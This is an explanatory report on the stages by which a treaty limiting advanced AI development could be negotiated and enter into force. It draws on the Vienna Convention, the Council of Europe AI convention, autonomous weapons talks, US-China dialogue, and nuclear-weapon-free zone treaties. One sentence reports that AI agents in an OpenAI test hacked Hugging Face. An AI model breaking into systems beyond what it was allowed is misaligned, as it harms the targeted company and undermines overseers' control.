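# How an international treaty on advanced AI could be negotiated in stages and brought into force

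## What steps turn a proposal into a treaty in force?

A treaty is a written agreement between states that creates obligations under international law. The UN Secretary-General is the custodian of more than 550 treaties among many states, on matters including refugees, cocoa and nuclear tests, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012). Researchers have recently drafted treaties on the development of advanced AI, but these drafts don't bind any government. For a treaty to take effect, governments have to agree to negotiate, settle a text, sign it, win approval at home and notify the other states of their consent. A government can drop out at any of these steps, and the obligations of those that complete them usually begin only when enough others have done the same.

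An AI treaty could regulate the training of models, the chips used for training, research into better methods, or the deployment of finished models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty that covers training, chips and research. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require official approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ceiling is lower than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in use. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The draft would also outlaw research that advances toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. People could keep using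 existing models. A treaty on deployment might instead require government tests before a company releases a model. The United States set up voluntary reviews of this kind in 2026, which *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an opinion piece in Persuasion, dismisses as far too weak.

Supporters want states to commit jointly because a state that stops alone lets its rivals take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would last perhaps a couple of years. These are rough guesses from people who favour a halt, although Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead at a similar seven months. Companies face the same problem. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of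 Unaligned AI* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, argued that even worried developers fear slowing down because competitors could overtake them. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), includes ending such races, between countries and between corporations, among the aims in its preamble.

Rivalry between the United States and China also makes the treaty hard to achieve. Washington fears that binding limits would weaken American firms while China advances under other rules, and Beijing has its own reasons to resist rules shaped elsewhere, according to Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026). Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist, and that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI capabilities and the American lead. Finke points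 out that a cap on training compute does not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms keep improving models under the cap. The 2025 draft includes a ban on research for this reason, but policing research is harder than counting chips.

### Treaties, declarations and resolutions

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the basic rules for making treaties. It has 119 parties, but its rules also matter for other states. LegaCarta's online guide, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, explains that the Convention largely writes down customary law, the rules that bind states through their settled practice.

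Article 2 of the Convention defines a treaty as a written international agreement between states, governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". Whether a document is a treaty therefore depends on whether the states meant it to create legal obligations, not on whether its title is "treaty", "protocol" or "accord".

A political declaration lacks that intention. At the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, more than 20 governments, including those of the United States and China, acknowledged in the Bletchley Declaration that advanced AI carries risks, many of which call for international cooperation (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). No parliament had to ratify it. A government that ignores such a declaration breaks a political promise and may damage its reputation, but it does not violate a treaty. A declaration is also complete on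 the day governments endorse it, which helps explain why they often produce one first.

A UN resolution is a decision of a UN body, and states vote on it without ratifying it. The General Assembly can use a resolution to call for a treaty but not to create one. In October 2026 its First Committee approved a resolution, with 163 states supporting it, that urged negotiations on autonomous weapons, which can attack without human control. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reported that a conference in Geneva declined to start them a month later. The Security Council has stronger powers and can impose sanctions that member states must carry out, as Wasil and colleagues note. Resolutions can also start the treaty-making process. Two General Assembly resolutions, of 1966 and 1967, convened the conference that adopted the Vienna Convention.

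### From first talks to an agreed text

Consider a hypothetical Training Limits Treaty that sixty states, including the United States and China, want to make. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require each party to register the large stocks of AI chips on its territory.

**Exploratory talks** come first. Officials and technical experts meet to find out whether other governments share their worry and what each might accept. The American and Chinese agreement of September 2026 to set up a hotline for AI accidents belongs at about this stage. It opens a channel between the two governments but does not limit either one's AI development. *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?* (Lee, 2026) welcomes it as perhaps the minimum common ground. Exploratory talks create no duty to negotiate, and a government can leave them by not turning up. They can also go on almost indefinitely.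 In an interview with Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation says that UN discussion of autonomous weapons dates back to 2013.

Next the sixty states need a **negotiating mandate**, a decision on what they will negotiate, where, and by what rules. A useful mandate is concrete, like the one a group of 50 states led by Ireland proposed before the Geneva conference of November 2026. Under that proposal, an expert group on autonomous weapons would negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and then report a draft protocol (Bot Mutiny, *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons*, 2026, summarising a Guardian report).

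The conference did not adopt that plan. It met under a weapons convention whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single country could block the result (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). Experts now have two years to develop that instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Even a mandate to negotiate would not have obliged any state to accept the outcome, because a mandate governs only the negotiation.

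Once they have a mandate, delegations **draft the text**. For the Training Limits Treaty, they have to define a training run, decide who inspects data centres, and write the final clauses on ratification, entry into force and withdrawal. The obligations in the draft are still proposals, and a delegation that dislikes them can press for changes or leave the negotiations.

**Adoption** ends the drafting. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, all the states that took part in drawing up the text must consent to it, unless they are meeting at an international conference. At a conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt the text, and the same majority can choose a different rule. If 54 of the sixty states vote, 36 can adopt the treaty over the objections of the other 18. Those 18 lose very little, because adoption doesn't commit any state to the limits on training, even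 the states that voted in favour. However, under Article 24(4), the clauses on how states give their consent, on reservations and on entry into force apply from adoption, because they govern the steps that remain.

### From signature to entry into force

The treaty then opens for **signature**. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can sign by virtue of their office. Anyone else needs a document called "full powers", which names the person and usually the treaty. Some treaties, mostly between two states, allow a government to consent to be bound by signature alone (Article 12). Large treaties usually require ratification after signature, as does the Training Limits Treaty. Its signatories do not yet have to obey the cap, but under Article 18 they must not act in ways that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A government that does not want to proceed can decline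 to sign or, if it has signed, make clear that it does not intend to become a party.

A government that wants to join a treaty without accepting all of its terms can try to make a **reservation**, a statement that excludes or modifies the legal effect of certain provisions for that state. Article 19 of the Convention allows a state to make a reservation when it signs or ratifies, unless the treaty forbids it, the treaty permits only other reservations, or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. If a signatory to the Training Limits Treaty reserved the right to exceed the cap in military projects, the reservation would very probably be incompatible, since a cap with a military exemption would not restrain the race between armed forces. Milder reservations are harder to judge. Under Article 20, other states generally have twelve months to object, and silence counts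 as acceptance. However, every party must accept the reservation if few states negotiated the treaty and each consented on the understanding that all would apply the whole of it. A small agreement among the leading AI powers might well fall under this stricter rule. Drafters can avoid such disputes by banning all reservations, as the statute of the International Criminal Court does.

**Approval at home** follows in most countries, under procedures that each constitution sets. An AI treaty binds states, but private companies do much of the training, so a government will usually need a domestic law that makes its companies obey the cap. If the legislature votes no, or the government never asks it to vote, the process ends there for that country. There is generally no deadline for approval. A vote in favour does not itself bind the state toward other states. That requires ratification in the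 international sense, and the United Nations handbook warns against confusing the two.

International ratification requires a separate document, signed by the head of state, head of government or foreign minister, that identifies the treaty and declares unambiguously that the state will carry it out. The government then delivers this instrument to the treaty's depositary, often the UN Secretary-General. This step is called the **deposit of ratification**, and under Article 16 of the Vienna Convention it normally establishes the state's consent. UN officials accept instruments by hand or by post, and will take a signed copy by e-mail if the original follows. A government can still decide not to deposit its instrument after a favourable vote. States that never signed the treaty can often join by accession, a single step under Article 15 with the same legal effect as ratification.

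A state that has deposited its instrument is a "contracting state". It becomes a "party" only at **entry into force**, when the treaty takes effect for it. Under Article 24, the negotiators can choose any condition for entry into force. If they choose none, every negotiating state must consent before the treaty takes effect, so any one of the sixty could block it indefinitely. Suppose the Training Limits Treaty is to enter into force 90 days after thirty states, including the United States and China, have ratified it. If thirty-five states deposit their instruments by March but China does not, the cap binds none of them unless they have agreed to apply it provisionally. If China then deposits on 1 June, the treaty enters into force on 30 August.

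An AI treaty could also never enter into force. Wasil and colleagues record that START II, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, never did because of disagreements between the two countries. Even the Vienna Convention, a treaty about procedure, was adopted in May 1969 but did not enter into force until January 1980.

From 30 August the parties must perform the treaty in good faith (Article 26), and none of them can use its domestic law to justify a failure to do so (Article 27). The treaty does not bind other states without their consent (Article 34), which is why supporters worry so much about who stays out. It also doesn't normally apply to events before it entered into force (Article 28). If a company trained a model at 10²⁵ FLOP the previous year, its government is not in breach unless the treaty covers existing models. A party that wants to leave must follow the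 treaty's own rules on withdrawal. If there are none, it must either get the consent of all the parties or show under Article 56 that the treaty implicitly allows withdrawal and give twelve months' notice.

### Stages and phases

A stage is a step in making the treaty, such as ratification, and the stages run from the first talks to entry into force. A phase is a period in which a given set of obligations applies. In the arrangement Finke analyses, for example, parties begin under a cap on training compute and raise it whenever an agreed condition is met, such as a council of experts finding that the risk has fallen far enough. Each increase begins a new phase. The Training Limits Treaty could pass through every stage and still be in its first phase.

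Writers on AI treaties do not always distinguish these terms. Scher and colleagues describe a "staged implementation" that builds gradually to their full agreement, but it is largely a plan for phases, since the obligations grow along the way. Finke classes the conditions for raising a cap as a kind of "reservation provision". In the Vienna Convention, however, a reservation is one state's statement about its own obligations, whereas a higher cap changes the obligation for every party.

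The parties can move to a new phase without new stages or further ratification if the Training Limits Treaty already contains the later caps and the conditions for them. If it contains only the first cap, they have to amend it. Under Articles 39 and 40 of the Convention, unless the treaty provides otherwise, they must negotiate and consent to the amendment much as they did the original treaty, and the amendment does not bind a party that refuses it. If most parties later amended the treaty to lower the cap to 10²³ FLOP, any party that refused the amendment could lawfully keep training at 10²⁴.

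## How far have governments got with agreements on AI?

No treaty in force in December 2026 limits how anyone develops AI. Governments have reached many agreements on AI, but most are political declarations. The only treaty devoted to AI that is open for ratification has a single ratification. Talks on autonomous weapons have stopped just short of formal negotiation, and the United States and China have agreed to little more than further talks.

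### The Council of Europe convention

The treaty that has gone furthest is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which deals with the technology's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, and its 46 member states include all 27 EU countries. As a framework convention, the treaty sets out general duties and institutions and leaves specific limits to later agreements.

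The early stages of the Council of Europe's AI treaty went quickly. One committee studied from 2019 to 2021 whether a treaty was feasible, and a second, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, began negotiating in 2022. All 46 Council members and the EU took part, as did eleven other states, which Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding AI* lists as Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. China and Russia did not participate. Sixty-eight representatives of companies, universities, campaign groups and international organisations also contributed.

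The foreign ministers of the Council of Europe's member states adopted its convention on AI in May 2024, after about two years of work (TRT World, *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*). The Convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The United States, Britain and the EU were among the ten signatories that day.

Parties must ensure that activities throughout the lifecycle of AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, they must prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, and they must provide for transparency, which can include identifying AI-generated content to users. Under Article 16, each party must also consider whether particular uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, but the decision remains with that party.

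These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, Article 3 requires each state to declare, when it signs or ratifies, whether it will apply the Convention's principles and obligations to them directly or take "other appropriate measures" against the same risks. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces three such declarations. Norway chose to apply them directly, and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply the obligations to companies through its AI Act, which it passed in 2024. It could therefore ratify without writing new rules for business, which may help explain why it ratified first.

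Such declarations differ from the reservations described in the previous section because the Convention itself offers the choice. A state that picks the looser option has therefore not excluded anything. Article 34 forbids all reservations except one that allows federal states to adjust the obligations to their division of powers.

**Exemptions.** Article 3 also removes a good deal from the Convention's reach:

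- National defence is outside it altogether.
- Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions.
- Research and development on systems not yet available for use is exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The third exemption matters most for a treaty on AI development. Suppose a company in a ratifying state trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the ceiling in the hypothetical Training Limits Treaty. The training run is research and development on an unreleased system, so the Convention would normally not apply to it. The Convention's duties would start to apply when the company tested the model in a way that could affect people's rights, or when somebody used it. Even if every state ratified the Convention, it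 would not limit the computing power used to train a new model or the model's capabilities.

Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* confirms that the Convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Once that threshold is met, three months must pass, and the Convention enters into force on the first day of the following month. Wahl writes of five states, but Article 30 refers to five "signatories", so the EU counts as one of the five even though it is not a state. It cannot count as one of the three, because it is not a member of the Council of Europe.

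The EU deposited the first ratification of the Convention on 15 May 2026, at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The Convention needs four more to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Ratification by Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and Japan would be enough. If Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay ratified instead, the Convention would have six ratifications but would not enter into force, because none of those five countries is a member.

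The three members will probably have to come from outside the EU, since no EU country has signed in its own name. Fifteen of the 19 members outside the EU have signed, and Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey have not. The threshold looks easy to reach on paper, since three of those fifteen and one more signatory would be enough.

On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories (20 states and the EU), one of which had ratified. Seventeen had signed within the first year, and Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania signed in the second. Only five of the eleven outside states that helped write the text had signed it.

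The Convention cannot be in force in December 2026. Even if four suitable states had ratified it the day after that count, the three-month wait would have lasted until late January, and the Convention could have entered into force on 1 February 2027 at the earliest.

The remaining signatories are still seeking approval at home or have not begun to. The European Parliament approved EU accession by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, before the member governments gave final approval, according to Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. North Macedonia, which signed in May 2026, plans to carry out a pre-ratification review and bring its national law into line, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*. Its justice minister praised the Convention for letting each state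 fit the measures to its own legal system. The United States looks unlikely to ratify for now. The Biden administration signed in 2024, but President Trump told the UN in September 2026 that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

So far, the treaty has taken about two years to negotiate, less than four months to go from adoption to opening for signature, and then twenty months to receive its first ratification. It exempts defence and most research and lets states choose how to deal with companies. A treaty that stopped companies from training their next models would require much more of its signatories.

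### Autonomous weapons

The most advanced talks on military AI take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 128-party treaty whose November 2026 conference the previous section described. The CCW dates from 1980 and is itself a framework convention, to which its parties add protocols that regulate particular weapons. The most recent protocol, from 2003, covers explosives left behind after war. Supporters of regulating autonomous weapons want a new protocol on them.

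**The earlier mandate.** The parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts on these weapons in 2016. They renewed its work in November 2023, according to the CCW's *Final report* (2025). The group was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). "Elements" are parts that a later agreement might contain. This wording let experts work on something close to treaty language while their governments avoided saying that they were negotiating a treaty.

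**The draft text.** The group's Dutch chair put the elements into a "rolling text", a draft he revised for successive sessions from 2024. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers any combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. That would include a drone that chose its own target and fired, but presumably not one whose operator had to approve each strike. The experts had agreed on even this description only provisionally, with the proviso that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

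In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that called this text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and by September 2026 the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair told the committee preparing the review conference (United Nations transcript, 2026). *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a legal commentary on EJIL: Talk!, has the subtitle "Consensus Without Agreement?", and the doubt was justified, because the report left governments to decide whether to turn anything the experts had agreed on into law.

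Meanwhile, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and in which every UN member has a vote, was pressing the CCW to go faster. Its 2025 resolution, supported by 156 states, asked the CCW parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. Its resolution of 29 October 2026 called on them to "advance to negotiations". That resolution was supported by 163 states, with 9 abstaining and Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voting against, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

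Majorities of this size show that most governments are willing to negotiate. They don't change the CCW's consensus rule.

Two proposals for a negotiating mandate were circulating before the 2026 review conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed the 25-day plan described in the previous section. On 23 October Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, offered a slower version, with fifteen days in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end. Both proposals specified what the negotiations should produce and by when. Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year limit and told states to reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol.

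Russia objected to the agenda when the conference opened on Monday 16 November. Citing accounts in Politico and NPR, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the EU, so the other delegations continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. A month before the conference, the Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command.

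Press accounts differ on which countries opposed binding rules. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey were also opposed, while France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts and Germany an "international instrument". Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays the Guardian, lists France and Germany among the opponents of a binding law. It also says that China, Iran and Ukraine supported a new protocol or were open to one. Diplomats quoted in the article accused Russia of bad faith but said the American delegates looked for a statement that everyone could accept. In both accounts, the opponents included several of the countries that develop these weapons.

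Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their demands in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing, according to Stanciuc. At 4:30 on Saturday morning, negotiators announced the agreement to "elaborate" an instrument, with a report from the experts due in 2028.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". She said that a binding instrument was still possible, but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026, A News reported. Løvold, whose newsletter favours a treaty, sees an instrument with no clear content or legal status that could be delayed further when it returns to the CCW. Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, said that the states were putting the problem off for another two years, the Associated Press reported.

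Nakamitsu has a point, because the experts' task has changed from assembling elements to drawing up an instrument. Like a negotiating mandate, the new decision also sets a subject, a forum and a decision rule. However, it leaves open whether the instrument will be a treaty, so it only comes close to being a negotiating mandate.

Even a strong protocol would not cover most AI development, because it would regulate only what armed forces deploy. It would not apply to a company training a more capable general-purpose model.

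### The United States and China

The United States and China, whose consent matters most to limits on advanced AI, have gone less far. Their officials held a first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the commitment in their accounts of the meeting, but they did not agree on a definition of human control or a means of verification. The United States had already adopted the same policy in 2022. The commitment was useful mainly because the two rivals took a joint position on a military use of AI.

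By September 2026, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's next meeting with Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). On 25 September, after the meeting, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The Chinese statement a day later called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026). The small difference in names suggests that the governments had not settled whether the dialogue was about superintelligence in particular or AI in general.

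It is unclear whether officials held the promised exchange. Trump and Xi met again in the week of the Geneva conference. The United States said they had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, according to Antena 3. The subject was therefore still on the leaders' agenda in November, but a mention at their meeting does not replace a working session where officials could compare proposals.

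That same week, the United States would not accept a binding treaty on those weapons. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* reports that earlier in 2026 both countries had declined to sign an international declaration on military AI, even though it was not binding. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, called the difficulty a prisoner's dilemma, because each government would gain if all held back but worries that a less scrupulous enemy would exploit its restraint. Talks on this track are still exploratory. An incident channel could still be worth having before any treaty exists, since it might stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack.

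### Summits and the United Nations

The AI summits have produced declarations but no steps toward a treaty. After the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, governments met in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026, and endorsed a new text each time. None of these texts is binding or gives anyone a mandate to negotiate. Support has not grown steadily either, as both the United States and Britain, which hosted the Bletchley summit, refused to sign the Paris statement.

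In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence on AI's capabilities and risks, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy, first in Geneva in July 2026 and then in New York in 2027. The Assembly limited both to civilian AI. Neither has the power to draft a treaty, but the panel could give future negotiators a shared account of the risks.

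In September 2026, the panel used that role to warn that current safeguards were "unravelling", after AI agents in an OpenAI test had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The warning came at the start of a week at the General Assembly that *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) summarises for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI. On the Monday, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries that declared that humans must keep control of AI. On the Tuesday, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of the technology. On the Wednesday, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

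These statements came closer to addressing AI development than anything in the Council of Europe convention or the weapons talks, but they were not binding. Trump rejected international governance in the same week, which showed that the United States, home to the leading AI companies, was not ready to turn them into commitments.

### A mandate to limit AI development

As of December 2026, no government appears to have formally proposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty limiting AI development. A leader's call for slower progress does not count, because a mandate needs a concrete proposal like those the seven countries and Schialer made for autonomous weapons. The existing detailed treaty texts come from researchers and campaigners, who cannot start a negotiation.

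Even the Aguirre statement, which calls for a halt to the most dangerous work, did not propose such a mandate that week. It urged every country to act at once through its own laws by licensing AI companies, making their executives criminally liable and barring firms that fail basic safety requirements from the market. National laws may well come sooner because they do not need consensus among rivals, but they do not remove the fear of falling behind.

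The table shows the stage that each process had reached by December 2026.

| Process | Participants | Stage | Legal force | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | 20 states and the EU have signed | Ratification: one of the five needed | Binding on parties once in force | No set date; entry into force no earlier than February 2027 |
| Autonomous weapons talks (CCW) | 128 parties | Edge of a negotiating mandate: experts will "elaborate" an instrument | None yet; form of the result undecided | Experts report in 2028 |
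| US–China dialogue and incident channel | United States and China | Exploratory talks | Political commitment | Exchange due by November 2026; unclear whether it took place |
| AI summit declarations | Varies by summit | Complete on endorsement; no treaty stage follows | Not binding | Geneva summit, 2027 |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Panel of experts; dialogue open to all UN members | Assessment and discussion | Not binding | Dialogue in New York, 2027 |
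| Declaration on human control of AI | 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway | Complete on adoption, September 2026 | Not binding | None announced |
| Treaty limiting AI development | None | No mandate known to have been tabled | None | None |

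## How did nuclear-weapon-free zones come into force?

Five treaties have created nuclear-weapon-free zones in Latin America and the Caribbean, the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia. The states in each zone have agreed not to make, acquire or host nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections. *The Geography of Nuclear Restraint in a Fragmenting Order* (Samuel, Pirnavskaia and Hesse, 2026) counts 120 countries, out of 195 in the world, that have excluded the weapons from their territory. All five treaties entered into force, several of them while important states were still outside, so they are a natural place to look for ways to start an AI treaty before everyone has agreed to it.

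### From the missile crisis to a signed text

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war. The following April the presidents of Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Ecuador and Mexico declared that they were ready to sign an agreement not to make, receive, store or test nuclear weapons. The declaration had no legal force, but in November the UN General Assembly supported the idea in resolution 1911.

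A meeting in Mexico City in November 1964 created a Preparatory Commission to draft a treaty. Preparatory commissions normally set up a treaty's institutions after negotiators have agreed on the text, but this one negotiated the text, under the Mexican diplomat Alfonso García Robles. It met in four sessions between March 1965 and February 1967. According to Military Wiki, a volunteer-written encyclopedia, the first two sessions mainly planned the work and the third prepared a draft. One of the Commission's two working groups studied inspection and other technical problems.

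Negotiators narrowed the treaty's definition of a nuclear weapon during drafting. Early versions included missiles and other delivery vehicles. At the third session, the Commission decided on a more concise definition. Article 5 of the original *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* (1967) covers only the explosive device and any carrier that cannot be separated from it. A government could therefore join without giving up its bombers or rockets.

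Under Article 1, parties may use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. They must also prevent anyone from testing, making, storing or deploying nuclear weapons on their territory, so no party could host another country's nuclear missiles as Cuba had done. Article 17 protects their right to nuclear energy.

The treaty opened for signature on 14 February 1967 in Tlatelolco, a district of Mexico City, less than four years after the presidential declaration. Fourteen states signed that day and seven more by the end of the year. Mexico is the depositary, and its record of signatures and ratifications appears in *Status del Tratado de Tlatelolco, sus protocolos adicionales y sus enmiendas* (1996), a document from OPANAL, the agency that the treaty created to supervise it. In December 1967 the General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 82 votes to none, with 28 abstentions and the United States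 in favour, according to *Latin America Nuclear Free Zone Treaty (1967)*, a reference page on atomicarchive.com.

### A threshold that each state could waive

Brazil had argued that the treaty should bind nobody until every state concerned had accepted it. Mexico wanted it to bind each state as soon as that state ratified. Article 28 gave both of them what they wanted. Its first paragraph sets four conditions for entry into force:

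- Every eligible state in the region ratifies the treaty.
- Every outside state that is responsible for territory in the region ratifies Protocol I.
- Every state with nuclear weapons ratifies Protocol II.
- The parties conclude safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nuclear material stays in civilian use.

The second paragraph allows any state to waive these conditions for itself, in whole or in part. The Federation of American Scientists' summary, *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America*, describes this as a right to declare the treaty effective unilaterally. A state can make the declaration when it ratifies or later, and the treaty then binds it along with all the other states that have waived the conditions.

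Mexico ratified the Treaty of Tlatelolco and waived its conditions for entry into force on 20 September 1967, and for seven months it was the only state bound by the treaty. El Salvador joined it on 22 April 1968, which is why some editions of the text give that day as the date of entry into force. Most references give 25 April 1969, when Barbados became the eleventh state to waive the conditions and Article 28 therefore required Mexico to convene the parties to set up the treaty's agency, OPANAL. Each state could thus bind itself by its own decision, but setting up the agency required eleven states.

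A state that waived the conditions in Article 28 could bring the treaty into force for itself early, but only over a smaller zone. Under Article 4, the zone at first consists only of the territories of the states for which the treaty is in force. Once the Article 28 conditions are met in full, it expands far into the Atlantic and the Pacific. The early parties thus took on duties at home, while the broader claim, which affected the navies of the great powers, could not take effect until those powers consented.

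Without the waiver, the treaty could not have entered into force for any state until 2002, 35 years after it opened for signature. France, the last state to ratify Protocol I, did so in August 1992, and Cuba did not ratify the treaty until October 2002.

### How the zone filled in

The *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* was in force for 14 states at the end of 1969 and for 22 by the end of 1977, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Only one more state joined in the next fourteen years. Another ten joined between 1992 and 2002, bringing the total to 33, which is every state in the region.

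The early parties to the Treaty of Tlatelolco were mostly states with little prospect of building a bomb. Argentina and Brazil, which had the region's most advanced nuclear programmes and distrusted each other, both stayed out for decades. Argentina signed the treaty in 1967 but did not ratify it. Brazil was the second state to ratify, in January 1968, but did not waive the treaty's conditions for entry into force. For more than 26 years it could truthfully say it had ratified the treaty without being bound by it. Chile did the same from 1974.

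Civilian governments replaced military ones in Argentina and Brazil during the 1980s, before the Treaty of Tlatelolco took effect for Argentina, Brazil and Chile. In 1991, Argentina and Brazil created a joint agency, ABACC, to inspect each other's nuclear material. Officials whom Samuel and colleagues interviewed repeatedly described it as one of the region's most important means of building confidence. The treaty itself also changed. Under the original Article 16, a party that suspected another could have OPANAL's Council send inspectors, who had full access to relevant places and information and whose findings went to all the parties, the UN and the Organization of American States. Argentina, Brazil and Chile wanted better protection for industrial secrets. Amendments adopted in 1992 allowed only the IAEA to carry out special inspections and barred recipients of a party's reports from passing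 on the information without that party's consent.

Argentina ratified and waived on 18 January 1994, Chile waived the same day, and Brazil followed on 30 May. It is hard to say how much the amendments contributed, because the two main rivals, Argentina and Brazil, had already decided to open their programmes to each other. They had largely made that decision for other reasons, but the amendments probably made it easier to carry through at home.

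Cuba, where the crisis began, was the last country in the region to join. It had long objected to the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay, and it did not sign the treaty until March 1995. The treaty came into full force throughout the region when Cuba deposited its ratification on 23 October 2002, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit group.

Belize and Guyana were willing to join but faced a different obstacle. The original treaty excluded territories disputed between an outside power and a Latin American state, and Guatemala claimed Belize while Venezuela claimed much of Guyana. That rule had made agreement possible in 1967, and the parties did not amend it until 1991. Belize signed in February 1992 and Guyana in 1995.

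### The four later zones

None of the four later zone treaties includes the waiver. Each requires a fixed number of ratifications, as the table shows. The table also gives the rounded time each treaty took to reach signature, and then to enter into force.

| Treaty and region | First proposal | Opened for signature | Threshold | Entry into force | Years to signature, then to force | Nuclear-weapon states that have ratified protocols |
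|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tlatelolco (Latin America and the Caribbean) | April 1963 | February 1967 | All eligible states, both protocols and safeguards, unless waived | April 1969, for eleven states | 4, then 2 | All five |
| Rarotonga (South Pacific) | 1975, at the UN | August 1985 | 8 ratifications | December 1986 | 10, then 1 | Britain, China, France, Russia |
| Bangkok (Southeast Asia) | Mid-1980s | December 1995 | 7 ratifications | March 1997 | About 11, then 1 | None |
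| Pelindaba (Africa) | July 1964 | April 1996 | 28 ratifications | July 2009 | 32, then 13 | Britain, China, France, Russia |
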